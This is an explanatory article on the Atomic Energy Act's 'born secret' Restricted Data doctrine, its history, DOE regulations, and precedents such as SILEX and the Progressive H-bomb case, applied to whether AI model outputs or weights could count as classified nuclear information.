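# The Atomic Energy Act's "born secret" doctrine and AI models

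## What Restricted Data is and why it is called "born secret"

Restricted Data (RD) is the category in United States law for secret information about nuclear weapons, the nuclear materials that go into them, and the use of those materials to produce energy. Congress created the category in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept it, with changes, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which is still in force. The Department of Energy (DOE) administers it. Most government secrets are classified when an official decides that disclosure would do harm. On the usual reading of the Act, however, information that fits the definition of RD is secret from the moment it exists, without any such decision and no matter who produced it. Officials and historians call this reading "born secret" or "born classified".

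AI models raise a case that Congress cannot have had in mind. Suppose a company with no government contract, government money or staff with security clearances trains a model on text from the open internet. A user asks the model about nuclear weapons, and its explanation happens to match something the government still holds secret. No official has looked at the model or the answer. Is the answer already RD, and if so, is the model RD too?

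The law could treat an AI model's training text, weights and outputs differently. In training, a developer runs large amounts of text through a model while a computer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model does. The finished weights are a file, usually a very large one, and nobody can read facts from it as they would from a document. The outputs are the text, code or calculations that the model produces in reply to requests. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them. Anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models, and the developer cannot take them back.

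### The definition

Section 11(y) of the 1954 Act (42 U.S.C. 2014(y)) is a single sentence, and the Department of Energy's *From the Director’s Office* (2006), a newsletter for the department's classification staff, quotes it in full. RD means "all data concerning" any of three subjects:

- the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons";
- "the production of special nuclear material", which means chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium;
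- the use of that material to produce energy.

Data fall outside the class only if the government has "declassified or removed" them under section 142 of the Act.

Most of the difficulty comes from "all data". The definition does not limit the data by author, owner, place or form, or by how dangerous they are. "Concerning" is also broad, because data can concern the design of a weapon without being enough to build anything. Read literally, the definition covers a great deal of ordinary physics. A textbook explanation of how a power reactor makes heat concerns the use of special nuclear material to produce energy, just as a warhead drawing concerns the design of a weapon. The legal difference is that the government has declassified the physics in the textbook.

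Under the Act itself, information becomes RD because of its subject matter alone, and risk matters only when someone considers declassifying it. Section 142, as it appears in the U.S. Code, requires "the Commission" to identify from time to time RD that it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security", and then to declassify it. (The Commission was the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress broke up in 1974. DOE has held its classification powers since 1977.) For data mainly about the military use of weapons, DOE and the Department of Defense decide together, using the different wording "unreasonable risk", and the President settles any disagreement.

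Section 142 also provides two ways for data to leave RD but stay secret. DOE and the Department of Defense can remove data on the military use of weapons, and DOE and the Director of National Intelligence can remove data on other countries' nuclear programs. Since January 2013, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, DOE and its partner agency have also been able to return some of this information to RD, including anything related to weapon design. Section 142 gives them no such power over data that DOE has fully declassified. Quist reports in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter in a history of security classification published by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, that officials long considered declassification irreversible. A 1998 DOE regulation qualified this by allowing the department to classify newly generated information in a subject area it has already declassified,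 provided the information has not spread widely in public.

### From the 1946 Act to the 1954 Act

In *Can Trump Just Declare Nuclear Secrets Unclassified?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2022) writes that the War Department sponsored a first bill that would have let a new Atomic Energy Commission write its own secrecy regulations. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the bomb, feared that such secrecy would keep growing and successfully lobbied against the bill. In December 1945, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a draft with almost no secrecy in it, nearly the opposite of the "born secret" doctrine. Basic science would stay open, and the government could keep particular applications secret under the Espionage Act of 1917, as it did with other military technology. In Wellerstein's comparison, the idea of a tank would be public, but the details of a particular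 tank might be secret.

The military doubted that anyone could keep science separate from its applications, and Quist writes that the line between them did prove hard to draw. Then, in early 1946, General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada to the press. McMahon's committee rewrote the bill, changing its section on the "dissemination of information" to one on the "control of information". Section 10 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) defined RD as all data on how to make or use atomic weapons, how to produce "fissionable material", or how to get power from it. The definition excluded data that the Commission decided could be published "without adversely affecting the common defense and security".

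RD includes everything by default and leaves an agency to take things out. This now looks like its most sweeping feature, but it began partly as a restraint on officials. Wellerstein explains that Congress wanted very wide secrecy about weapons but did not trust the Commission with the power to extend it. McMahon said the Commission "can only reduce—it can not enlarge—the scope of the crime."

By 1954 the government wanted American companies to build nuclear power stations, and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries. The 1946 rules were too strict to allow either. The new Act directed the Commission to encourage the spread of technical information to promote industrial progress and public understanding, whereas the old one had mentioned only scientific progress. It also changed the test for declassification from whether publication might "adversely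 affect" security to whether it posed an "undue risk". Almost any publication might affect security in some small way, but "undue risk" leaves room for judgment, and Quist reads the change as a deliberate shift toward releasing more information.

The definition changed little. "Fissionable material" became "special nuclear material", "power" became "energy", and Congress added the word "design". The addition of "design" probably matters most for AI models. An explanation of how part of a weapon works is plainly about design, but under the 1946 wording a prosecutor would have had to argue that it concerned manufacture or utilization.

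### Other categories, and levels

The government has several other ways to control information, and some of their names mislead.

| Category | Legal basis | What puts information in it | Classified? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted Data | Atomic Energy Act, section 11(y) | Its subject matter, on the born secret reading | Yes |
| Formerly Restricted Data | Atomic Energy Act, section 142(d) | A joint decision by DOE and the Department of Defense | Yes |
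| National Security Information | Executive order | A decision by an authorized official | Yes |
| Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information | Atomic Energy Act, section 148 | DOE identifies it under its own rules | No, but DOE limits its release |

National Security Information is the ordinary kind of government secret. The President sets its rules, at present through Executive Order 13526 of December 2009, which the Code of Federal Regulations still cited in June 2026. Information enters this category only when an official with the right authority makes what Quist calls a positive determination. Quist also treats RD as unique in covering information that the government neither owns nor controls. If the model of the company in the example gave an alarming answer about radar, built from public sources, the information would belong to the company and the executive order would not ordinarily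 cover it. An answer about warhead design might still be RD. Authority over National Security Information comes from the President, who can presumably declassify it. For RD, Wellerstein notes that the Act gives the President an explicit role in declassification only as a tie-breaker between two departments.

Formerly Restricted Data (FRD) is still classified, despite its name. It mainly covers the military use of nuclear weapons, such as stockpile numbers and deployment locations. Congress created the category in 1954 so that military personnel could work with this information on their ordinary clearances. *Responsible Openness* (1997), a report by DOE's Openness Advisory Panel of outside advisers, recommended abolishing FRD and moving its contents into either RD or National Security Information, but Congress has kept the category.

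In 1981, Congress gave the Department of Energy (DOE) the power to withhold some information, largely about the security of nuclear sites and materials, without classifying it. This information is called Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information. The Openness Advisory Panel complained that the label had since spread to many other subjects. DOE tightened its rules in *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (2008), partly to stop overuse.

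Confidential, Secret and Top Secret are levels, which rank how much damage disclosure would do. RD is a category, which depends on what the information is about and which law governs it. Every classified document has both a level and a category. The Department of Energy newsletter describes a case that had confused department staff, in which a reviewer finds that a document marked Top Secret FRD should be Secret RD. The reviewer has to lower the level and raise the category, and the two steps require different kinds of authority. Top Secret therefore does not outrank RD, and nobody can tell from the level alone whether the Atomic Energy Act applies.

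### Where the "born secret" reading comes from

The Openness Advisory Panel pointed out that the phrase "born classified" appears nowhere in the Act. The Act also does not describe RD as classified. Wellerstein writes that "over the years" officials came to read "all data" very literally, so that it covered anyone's work, inside or outside government. His book *Restricted Data* (2021), quoted in a Physics World review, says the statute "was open to the interpretation" that nuclear weapons information is born secret. Wellerstein finds that the people who created the category do not seem to have foreseen that interpretation. The government nevertheless argued for it in court in 1979, when it sued to stop a magazine from printing Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb, as DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues recount in *Born Secret* (1981).

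Still, the text supports this reading well. Congress provided ways to remove information from the Restricted Data (RD) class but no way to add it. Quist concludes that the government has no power to make information RD and can only declassify it. If that is right, information must already be RD before any official sees it, or the class would be empty. Section 142 is consistent with this, since an agency can declassify only what is already classified. Quist also argues on policy grounds that a new discovery about nuclear weapons might be too important to leave uncontrolled until officials could meet.

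Quist also relies on the provision for removing information about foreign programs from the RD category. No American official was present when a foreign laboratory made a discovery, yet section 142 assumes that the information is RD until DOE removes it. This argument seems weaker, because the agencies are removing intelligence in their own files, and the section can make sense without treating every foreign physicist's notes as RD. A different part of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* is better evidence that Congress was thinking about private work. It required anyone who made an invention useful in atomic weapons to report it to the Commission, generally within sixty days, or to describe it in a patent application.

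The case for a narrower reading starts with sections 141 and 142, which Congress addressed to an agency. They direct it to control dissemination, keep RD under review, and revise classification guides written "for the guidance of those in the atomic energy program". These instructions suit information that the program itself holds. Section 141 also provides that the spread of scientific and technical information "should be permitted and encouraged", which is hard to reconcile with automatic secrecy for whatever a private researcher works out. On this view, section 11(y) defines a subject over which DOE has authority, and a particular piece of information becomes secret when DOE identifies it. McMahon's remark about the Commission does not settle the matter, because it concerned the limits of official power, not the position of a private physicist. Against this reading, Congress could easily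 have limited RD to the government's own data but did not, and the penalties in the 1946 Act applied to "whoever" held RD, "lawfully or unlawfully".

DOE has moved considerably closer to the narrower position. In a 2006 newsletter, it called "born classified" "the phrase that won't die" and told staff to stop using it. The new wording was "may be classified upon review". DOE reasoned that the old idea had suited the early years, when discoveries came quickly. By 2006 it had declassified many subjects and listed most of what remained in its guides, so new RD was rare. When no guide covered some information, staff were to protect it provisionally as RD and send it to the Director of the Office of Classification, who had 90 days to decide.

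Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, new information is RD only if it fits the statutory definition and its unauthorized release can "reasonably be expected to cause undue risk". Congress attached this risk test to declassification, but DOE now also applies it when deciding whether new information is RD. For information that people in the United States generate privately, without a government contract, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to determine in writing whether it is RD, and neither may delegate the task.

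It is doubtful that the Act allows this. Quist objected to the 1998 version of the rules, which told officials not to "classify" information if there was significant doubt about the need to do so. In Quist's view, the Act already classifies the information, and an official can only recognize it as RD or declassify it. The Openness Advisory Panel favored the policy but seems to have read the law the same way, since it urged DOE to support an amendment requiring an "affirmative action by Government", which would have been pointless if the Act already required such action. Congress has not passed the amendment.

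For the company in the example, the answer depends on whether one follows the Act or DOE's regulations. Read literally, the Act makes the model's explanation RD as soon as it appears on the user's screen, even though neither the user nor the company can know this, because only people with clearances can compare it with the secret. Under the regulations, the explanation is not RD until the Secretary or Deputy Secretary has signed a determination. That protection is less secure than a statute because DOE can change its regulations without Congress. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* records changes to these rules in July 2026, though they still required a written determination that August.

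## How the doctrine has been applied to private work

If the literal reading is right, nuclear weapons information is secret no matter who worked it out. Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?*, which applies the doctrine to AI models, describes such information as secret "regardless of how it was developed or by whom". Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists said in Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) that if a private citizen sketched a weapon design on a napkin, the government could in theory claim the napkin.

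Officials have rarely tried to apply the doctrine to private work. In the publicly known cases, the people doing the work usually already had some connection with the government, and officials mostly got what they wanted by asking.

### Gas centrifuges in the 1960s

Natural uranium contains too little of the isotope uranium-235 for a bomb or for most power reactors. A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium, which means raising the proportion of uranium-235. Data about centrifuges therefore concern the production of special nuclear material, so they fall within the definition of Restricted Data (RD). According to the National Security Archive's *It would "Not be too Difficult" to Build a Secret Plant* (2012), officials at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) were warning by the early 1960s that a country could build a centrifuge plant in secret. They wanted the United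 States and its allies to classify the technology and control its export.

In the mid-to-late 1960s the AEC asked four American companies to stop their own centrifuge research, and they did. Quist writes that the companies held access permits, which the AEC had issued since 1955 so that businesses could see RD with civilian uses. He does not say how much of their research drew on RD they had seen under the permits.

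This is weak evidence for the "no matter who" part of the doctrine, because the companies had come to the government for access before the dispute began. The AEC also asked for more than RD status requires. Quist reads the Act as forbidding people to pass RD to anyone unauthorized, but not to generate it. The AEC asked the companies to end the research itself, and they agreed. According to Quist, the Progressive case of 1979 is the only one in which the government sued a private party that refused to comply.

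The AEC was more relaxed about newer ways of separating isotopes. Under notices it published in 1967 and 1972, researchers could work openly on any method other than gas centrifuges and gaseous diffusion (an older enrichment process) until the method showed a "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities of special nuclear material. Quist remarks that this information was classified at "adolescence" rather than at birth.

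The arrangement can be read as the AEC using its power under section 142 to declassify the early research in advance, which seems legally consistent with the born secret reading. But it still depended on researchers coming forward. Under the 1972 notice, as Secrecy News describes it in a later article, "any person" working on isotope separation was to notify the AEC after demonstrating a process, so that the AEC could say what was classified. Someone who demonstrated a process and never reported it would have held RD that no official knew about.

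### KMS Industries and laser fusion

KMS Industries, a private company run by Keeve Siegel, took up laser fusion around 1969, hoping to build small power reactors. Laser fusion means firing lasers at tiny pellets of fuel so that atomic nuclei join and release energy. The physics overlapped with that of the hydrogen bomb.

Keith Brueckner of the University of California, San Diego, the scientist behind the project, had learned how hydrogen bombs worked as a consultant at Los Alamos in 1953 (Wellerstein, 2008, *Interview of Keith Brueckner*). He made his first calculations on laser fusion for the AEC, under a classified contract that the university could not take on. KMS, where he was already a consultant, was interested in it.

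Brueckner took the promising results to the AEC's director of classification, who suggested applying for patents. But in 1969, AEC security officials told Brueckner that the work was classified and had to stop. He and Siegel went to the commissioners, and the chairman, Glenn Seaborg, decided to let KMS continue. Nearly forty years later, Brueckner recalled a delay of only a few months and thought the AEC had been strict but fair, though Wellerstein notes that the letters from the time give a different impression.

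KMS then set up a laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan, with about forty scientists and private money, including some from an oil company. The company could announce results but not explain how it had got them. *KMS claims thermonuclear neutrons from laser implosion* (Physics Today, 1974) reported that the company issued a press release in May 1974 about neutrons that it believed came from fusion. Brueckner assumed that the AEC must have approved the early statements, since they came out of a classified program. He had been upset in 1972, when scientists at the government's Livermore laboratory published ideas that he had not been free to publish.

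It is not clear how much of the KMS work was new. A Los Alamos physicist accused Brueckner of stealing the ideas. Brueckner denied knowing of any earlier secret work on laser fusion but accepted that his knowledge of hydrogen bombs had probably influenced his designs. Kidder's *Laser Fusion* dates Livermore's program to 1962, well before KMS began, so the government may already have had much of the same information.

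The AEC's authority came from the Act. Quist says that Congress adopted the term "special nuclear material" in 1954 mainly to bring fusion fuel within the law, so a fusion reactor could fall under the energy part of the Restricted Data definition even without any mention of weapons. Bryan Siebert, a former head of classification at DOE, told Secrecy News that officials had considered some of the KMS technology classified. By 1976 the company was working for the government. *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc* (1978), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that KMS had met the requirements of its 1976 and 1977 contracts.

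KMS is probably the best evidence that officials thought RD reached privately funded work, because the AEC controlled what the company could publish about research it was paying for itself. It is weak evidence on whether RD reaches somebody with no access at all, since the central figure had a clearance, an AEC contract and detailed knowledge of weapons. The AEC ordered KMS to stop but let it carry on after hearing the company's arguments, so the commissioners did not treat the legal position as settling what should happen. Scienceline (2015) goes too far in describing "complete secrecy" over all nuclear technology, public and private, since KMS kept working and issued press releases.

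### The Princeton student's paper

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a physics undergraduate at Princeton, designed an atomic bomb on paper using only public information, to show that the government needed stronger safeguards on plutonium. Of the people in these cases, Phillips most resembles an AI model trained on the open internet, because he had no clearance, no contract and no secret documents. The government had run a similar exercise in the 1960s, the Nth Country Experiment, but it gave the young physicists who took part clearances first because it expected their design to be secret.

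Zhang and Henderson state that the government classified Phillips's paper and made distributing it illegal under the Act, and other writers repeat this. If true, it would be a strong precedent, since the government would have declared secret something a private person had put together entirely from public sources.

There is little evidence that the government acted in Phillips's case. Zhang and Henderson do not name an order, an official or a date. Quist lists several disputes over privately generated Restricted Data, beginning with a 1950 magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, but does not include Phillips. Two DOE classification directors, one serving and one retired, recalled earlier cases of classifying private information for Secrecy News, which does not report either of them mentioning Phillips. These omissions do not prove that the government did nothing, because the directors were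 speaking from memory and Quist did not claim that his list was complete.

It is also unclear what "classified" would mean here. DOE had no published procedure for private information until 1998, so there is no formal notice from 1976 to look for. An official might have told Phillips or the university that the paper contained RD. The university might have kept it out of circulation without any order. Or later writers might have inferred that the paper was classified because a bomb design is born secret. In that last case, using Phillips as evidence that the government applies the doctrine would be circular, because the claim that his paper was classified was itself inferred from the doctrine.

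The claim is best treated as unconfirmed. Zhang and Henderson also use Phillips to argue that models become more likely to produce RD as they approach the ability of a physics undergraduate. That argument does not depend on what the government did with the paper.

### SILEX

The clearest case concerns Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation (SILEX), which uses lasers to enrich uranium. Silex Systems, an Australian company, had been developing it since 1992. USEC, an American enrichment company, bought the rights to evaluate and develop it in 1996.

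On June 26, 2001, DOE published its *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001). The notice is only a few sentences long. It names the two companies and announces that the Secretary of Energy has decided to classify "certain privately generated information" about the process as RD, but does not describe the information or give a reason. Officials explained to Aftergood that the process could help enrich uranium for weapons as well as power stations.

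The notice cites the Act and DOE's 1998 regulation, and Quist calls this the first classification of private information under that regulation. A DOE official told Secrecy News that the process had been "non-adversarial" and that the owners would not contest the decision. Classification did not end the project. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later licensed a plant in North Carolina to use SILEX, despite objections from arms control groups that the technology could help weapons spread.

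SILEX fits the born secret theory badly. If RD status were automatic, the important elements of the process would have been RD when Australian scientists first worked them out, perhaps as early as 1992. DOE announced its decision nine years later. The notice describes the Secretary as deciding "to classify" the information and does not suggest that it was already RD. The AEC's old policy on isotope separation, under which secrecy began when a process showed practical promise, explains the delay better.

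FAS's *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* called SILEX "the rarest of birds" in American classification policy. Aftergood later wrote that it was unique, but corrected this after Andrew Weston-Dawkes, then head of DOE's Office of Classification, told Secrecy News that he knew of at least one other case, involving a different kind of laser enrichment. He also described "a long history of us going out to people" in the private sector whose work might need review. Most of those approaches probably left no public record, so a count of formal decisions would understate how often DOE has intervened.

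### The current rule on private information

Under section 1045.90 of DOE's nuclear classification regulation (10 CFR Part 1045), information that private entities generate, and that the government does not own or control, can be Restricted Data only after the Secretary or Deputy Secretary signs a determination. DOE must then notify the public through the Federal Register. The notice can leave out all details, and it must protect both national security and the private party's interests.

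The rule's wording has changed since SILEX. Under the older version, preserved in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Privately generated restricted data* (2013), DOE could "classify RD which is privately generated", which suggests that the information is already RD before DOE classifies it. Under the current text, DOE may classify privately generated information "as RD", which suggests that the information becomes RD when DOE classifies it. The change moves the rule slightly further from the born secret reading, although the older version also included the phrase "classified as RD" in its next sentence.

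The Code of Federal Regulations does not require DOE to look for private information. Section 1045.90 sets no deadline for a decision and does not clearly require a notice when the Secretary decides that information is not RD, so a company could wait a long time without learning whether its information is RD. Any member of the public may write to the Director of the Office of Classification with a question about the rules. Under the regulation, DOE is to try to reply within 60 days, and no one is to face retribution for asking. But this process covers questions about policy and procedure, and does not give anyone a right to a ruling on a particular piece of information.

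Other parts of the regulation are harder to reconcile with section 1045.90. Part 1045 repeats the statutory definition of RD, including the words "all data", and applies to anyone who generates information that might be RD. New information within the definition is also presumed classified until the Director of the Office of Classification decides. Together, these provisions could mean that a private company must treat a discovery as secret until the Director decides. But the presumption probably covers only information from the government's own program, because the Director's decision ends the presumption and the Director has no power to decide that private information is RD.

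A more serious difficulty arises when the government already holds the information. The regulation defines information as facts or knowledge, separate from the document or file that contains them. If a private person independently works out a fact that DOE's classification guides already list as RD, DOE could argue that the fact has been RD for decades, that nobody has generated new information, and that the Secretary has nothing to decide. An ordinary reviewer could then compare the person's document with the guide and find that the document contains RD. Aftergood similarly distinguishes SILEX, a new invention, from disputes over articles such as Howard Morland's, which concerned information the government had already classified.

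Section 1045.90 does not settle whether a private party who independently rediscovers an existing secret has "generated" it. The section refers to information "generated by private entities", and a person who works something out without help has generated it in the ordinary sense of the word. On that reading, the Secretary must still sign a determination. The known formal use of the provision, SILEX, involved a new technology, so it gives little guidance on what DOE would do about a rediscovered secret. The AI company in the earlier example, whose model's output happened to match an existing secret, can rely on the need for a signed determination only if rediscovery counts as generating information.

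The regulation gives some idea of what would count as RD when the Secretary has to decide. DOE presumes that detailed designs and functional descriptions of nuclear explosives are RD, along with details of the critical steps in producing nuclear material. It presumes that basic science and general descriptions of production processes are unclassified. For new information, the Director must consider whether it would help terrorists or other countries, and whether it is so widely known that classifying it would damage the classification system's credibility. The regulation does not specify whether the Secretary must consider the same factors for private information, though the basic requirement of undue risk applies to all new RD.

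The doctrine is therefore less automatic in practice than in theory. DOE could still argue that a determination only recognizes a status the information had from the start, which would matter to anyone who had already shared it. But in the cases where the government's actions are well documented, it dealt with particular people about particular work, and the supposed RD status had no visible effect on them until then. Official silence is not evidence that information is unclassified, though, because DOE may not know about the information and its policy is not to comment publicly on suspected secrets.

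DOE has also considered letting these rules expire. A rule it issued in May 2026 would have ended Part 1045 after five years unless DOE extended it (Department of Energy, 2026). The department withdrew the rule on July 9 after adverse comments, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), but a companion proposal with the same aim remains open. If Part 1045 lapsed, the Act's definition of RD would still apply, but private parties would lose the requirement for a signed and published decision.

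### How AI developers compare

Like KMS and the owners of SILEX, an AI developer is a business that spends private money on a technology with mostly civilian uses, and it usually has good reasons to stay on friendly terms with the government. Quiet requests could therefore work on large AI companies, as they did on the four centrifuge companies. Zhang and Henderson expect that private conversations with officials might be enough for "a handful of big labs" but argue that smaller developers will need a clear process.

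However, the government had more leverage over the nuclear companies. The centrifuge researchers needed permits to see RD, Brueckner needed a clearance, and nobody could build a SILEX plant without a license. A company that trains a general-purpose model on public text needs none of these from DOE. If it also has no government contracts, it is closer to the position of Phillips, whose case is the one where the government's response is least certain.

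The nuclear inventors also knew what they had made. Silex Systems could describe its process to an official, and the AEC assumed in its 1972 notice that researchers would recognize a successful demonstration and report it. An AI developer may not know that its model can produce a particular explanation until a user asks for it. The "adolescence" test has no obvious equivalent for AI models, because a model's first reply on a subject can be a full answer.

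A signed determination would also be awkward to use. One determination could cover a fact however the model phrased it, since the regulation treats information as separate from its wording. But the SILEX notice named the companies, and a similar notice naming an AI developer would tell every reader which model to question. If DOE left the name out, the public would learn only that some private party had produced Restricted Data.

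The four centrifuge companies could comply by stopping their research, and KMS by keeping its methods secret. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can similarly block certain answers or withdraw the model, but neither step affects weights it has already published.

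## The Progressive case of 1979

In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, after it turned down the kind of request that the centrifuge companies had accepted. *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* is the closest the courts have come to ruling on the born secret doctrine. The case is also closer to the earlier example of the AI company than KMS or SILEX is, because the writer had no clearance or government contract and pieced together an account of the hydrogen bomb from published sources and conversations.

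### How the article came about

The Progressive, a monthly magazine from Madison, Wisconsin, then had a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editors asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer with a few undergraduate science courses, to write about secrecy in the nuclear weapons program. The fullest account of his work comes from DeVolpi and colleagues, four physicists who reviewed a draft of the article and later gave evidence against the government. They were not neutral, but they quote the court filings at length.

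Morland spent six months on the article. He read encyclopedias and the Congressional Record, interviewed officials, and toured weapons plants on visits that DOE arranged. He drew diagrams and kept asking knowledgeable people whether the diagrams were right, which he later called "a process of elimination". At the University of Alabama, he asked a group of about thirty students in a dormitory whether anyone knew how the weapon worked. One student's answer was not quite correct, but it implied two of the ideas that the government later called secret. The government at first censored the answer when Morland included it in an affidavit (a sworn written statement).

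Morland's sources may not all have been public. He remarked that people who make weapons "enjoy talking shop", and some of those he talked to may have let slip more than they should have. Two government experts charged, in affidavits withheld from the public, that someone with access to secret designs must have guided him. DeVolpi and colleagues later examined the government's analysis and found nothing to support the charge, and the government never prosecuted anyone for a leak.

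DOE received the article twice. Sam Day, the managing editor, had sent drafts to outside reviewers, and a graduate student passed his copy to George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT. Rathjens urged the editors not to print the article. When they refused, he gave the draft to DOE and told the editors he had done so. Day then delivered a copy himself on February 27, 1979, and asked the department to check its technical accuracy.

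DOE's director of classification and an assistant secretary decided that a significant portion of the article was RD. On March 1 the department's general counsel telephoned the editors and asked them not to publish. Officials met them the next day and offered to help rewrite the secret passages. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, a retrospective account, editor Erwin Knoll replied that he was "incredulous" that a writer of Morland's limited background could so easily reach such an important secret. On March 7 the magazine's lawyer told DOE that it would publish unless a court stopped it, and the government sued the following day.

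The current rule on signed determinations did not exist in 1979, and DOE did not treat the article as new information. The court found that the officials had identified material that the Act "requires to be classified", and that this material "remains classified". The officials were comparing Morland's text with secrets the government already held, as DOE might still do if someone rediscovered a secret.

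### What the government argued

The Act forbids anyone to communicate, transmit or disclose Restricted Data "with reason to believe" that it will be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. It also lets the government ask a court to stop a violation before it happens. In this case, the government wanted a temporary restraining order, then a preliminary injunction lasting until the court decided the case, and finally a permanent injunction. Each would be a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before publication. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional.

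The government did not ask to suppress the whole article. It proposed deleting about a fifth, which it said contained three secret concepts.

The government's lawyers first argued that it made no difference who had worked the information out. *'Born Classified'*, a New York Law Journal column (Goodale, 1979), quotes their brief as saying that even if some of the Restricted Data was Morland's original work, this "would not change its status as secret Restricted Data". Congress had thought the "classified at birth" concept necessary so that nobody could release sensitive information before the government had assessed it. In a later brief, the lawyers added that the concept was "not so surprising", because the 1946 Act had made the production of fissionable material a government monopoly.

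The government's appeal to the monopoly is not very persuasive for 1979, because the 1954 Act had already opened nuclear power to private companies. The government also pointed out that Congress had not changed the Atomic Energy Commission's interpretation, but Congress may leave an interpretation alone for many reasons, including that nobody has challenged it.

The government also argued that the article was dangerous because it set out concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". It admitted that some of the information was already public, but claimed that the article had a core that nobody had published. On this theory, the government could classify public information once somebody had collected and synthesized it into something harmful enough.

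The government needed a theory of this kind because the definition of RD excludes declassified data. If DOE has declassified every fact in an article, the government has to explain how the article can still be secret. It can argue that the connection between the facts is itself data that DOE has not declassified. This makes some sense, because if ten published sketches of a machine disagree and only one is correct, a person who works out which one has learned something the sketches do not reveal. The government said that Morland had done much the same.

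The theory is hard to limit. Goodale, then executive vice president of the New York Times Company, objected that all invention "is a combination of facts in the public domain", so the theory would immediately make any invention in the nuclear field government property. The magazine's lawyers cited Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Heine*, an Espionage Act case, which reasoned that once information is public, the advantage to a foreign country cannot lie in "condensing and rearranging it".

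Hand's reasoning does not fully answer the government, because a new conclusion is more than a rearrangement. The government's theory seems stronger when an expert would learn something new from the combination than when it would only save the expert research time. Most of the technical evidence in the case was about which of these Morland had done. The same question arises when an AI model combines the information.

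Goodale also wrote that, if the government was right, it "could have enjoined" John Aristotle Phillips's Princeton paper. He gets the paper's date wrong, so he is not fully reliable on this, but his remark is a further reason to doubt that anyone classified the paper.

### What the defense argued

The magazine's lawyers made five main points:

- The government had not met the heavy burden that the First Amendment places on anyone seeking a prior restraint.
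- The information was in the public domain, so the Act did not cover it.
- Spreading information that is already public cannot injure the country.
- The Act did not really authorize prior restraint.
- If it did, it was too vague and too broad to be constitutional.

The defendants did not contest the government's right to bring criminal charges after publication, so the case was mainly about whether a court could stop the article in advance.

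Theodore Postol, a physicist with no experience of weapons research, swore that any competent physicist could reach Morland's conclusions from a published encyclopedia article "not within years, but within hours". Seven other physicists, some of whom had worked on the Manhattan Project or at a weapons laboratory, supported him. Ray Kidder, a senior weapons physicist at the government's Livermore laboratory, swore that a leading government affidavit was misleading and partly wrong. His evidence carried more weight than most because he knew the actual designs.

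The vagueness argument matters most outside journalism. A group of national media organizations asked the court whether anyone could lawfully describe the blast at Hiroshima. Presumably they could, and many people had. But under the Act, earlier publication does not prove that the government has declassified something, so a writer cannot tell from published sources what is still RD. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) added that the definition of forbidden information depended on the "ad hoc judgment of the Executive Branch". However, DOE had warned Morland and his editors that the article contained RD and had offered to work with them on the offending passages.

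Goodale disputed the government's reading of the word "communicate". In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The trial judge in that case had held that "communicate" in the Espionage Act did not include "publish", and Goodale thought that Congress had probably copied the language into the Atomic Energy Act. His point about "communicate" is fair, but the Atomic Energy Act also forbids anyone to "disclose" RD, and printing something in a magazine discloses it in the ordinary sense.

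The defense lawyers argued that there was no secret, which was awkward because the magazine had titled the article "The H-Bomb Secret". Morland saw no contradiction, since his point was that what people took for the ultimate secret "is not really a secret at all".

### Judge Warren's reasoning

The local federal judge disqualified himself, and Robert Warren of Milwaukee took the case. Warren issued a temporary restraining order on March 9, granted the preliminary injunction after a hearing on March 26, and signed formal findings on March 28. His opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), began from the presumption against prior restraint and then explained why the government had overcome it.

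Warren first considered whether the information was public. He heard no live testimony from the experts and based his decision on the affidavits and the lawyers' arguments. The ACLU had suggested independent experts to advise the court, but he thought they would only add to the opinions on both sides. He concluded that the article contained concepts vital to the hydrogen bomb that he could not find in the public realm. He relied particularly on Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate and government consultant, who swore that the public literature did not reveal the design described in the article.

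Warren also considered the possibility that some of the information was public. He reasoned that Morland had needed skill to pick out the relevant facts, ask the right questions and make good guesses. He compared Morland to the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in Life magazine, to show that a capable and persistent person can learn things from open sources that are not obvious to others. Warren came close to adopting the government's theory about combination, but he did not set out a general rule for when public facts become secret together.

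Judge Warren did not think the article was a set of instructions. He wrote that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", since the work needs a large industry and many scientists. But he was concerned that the article might help a medium-sized nation avoid "blind alleys" and get the weapon sooner. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb at the time, more than a quarter of a century after the first American test.

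Warren quoted the Act's definition of RD, held that "communicates, transmits or discloses" includes publishing in a magazine, and found the Act neither vague nor overbroad "as applied to this case". He gave almost no reasons for these conclusions. He never separately discussed whether RD includes information that a private person works out alone. He must have assumed that it does, since he found that publication would probably violate the Act and did not find that Morland had used government documents.

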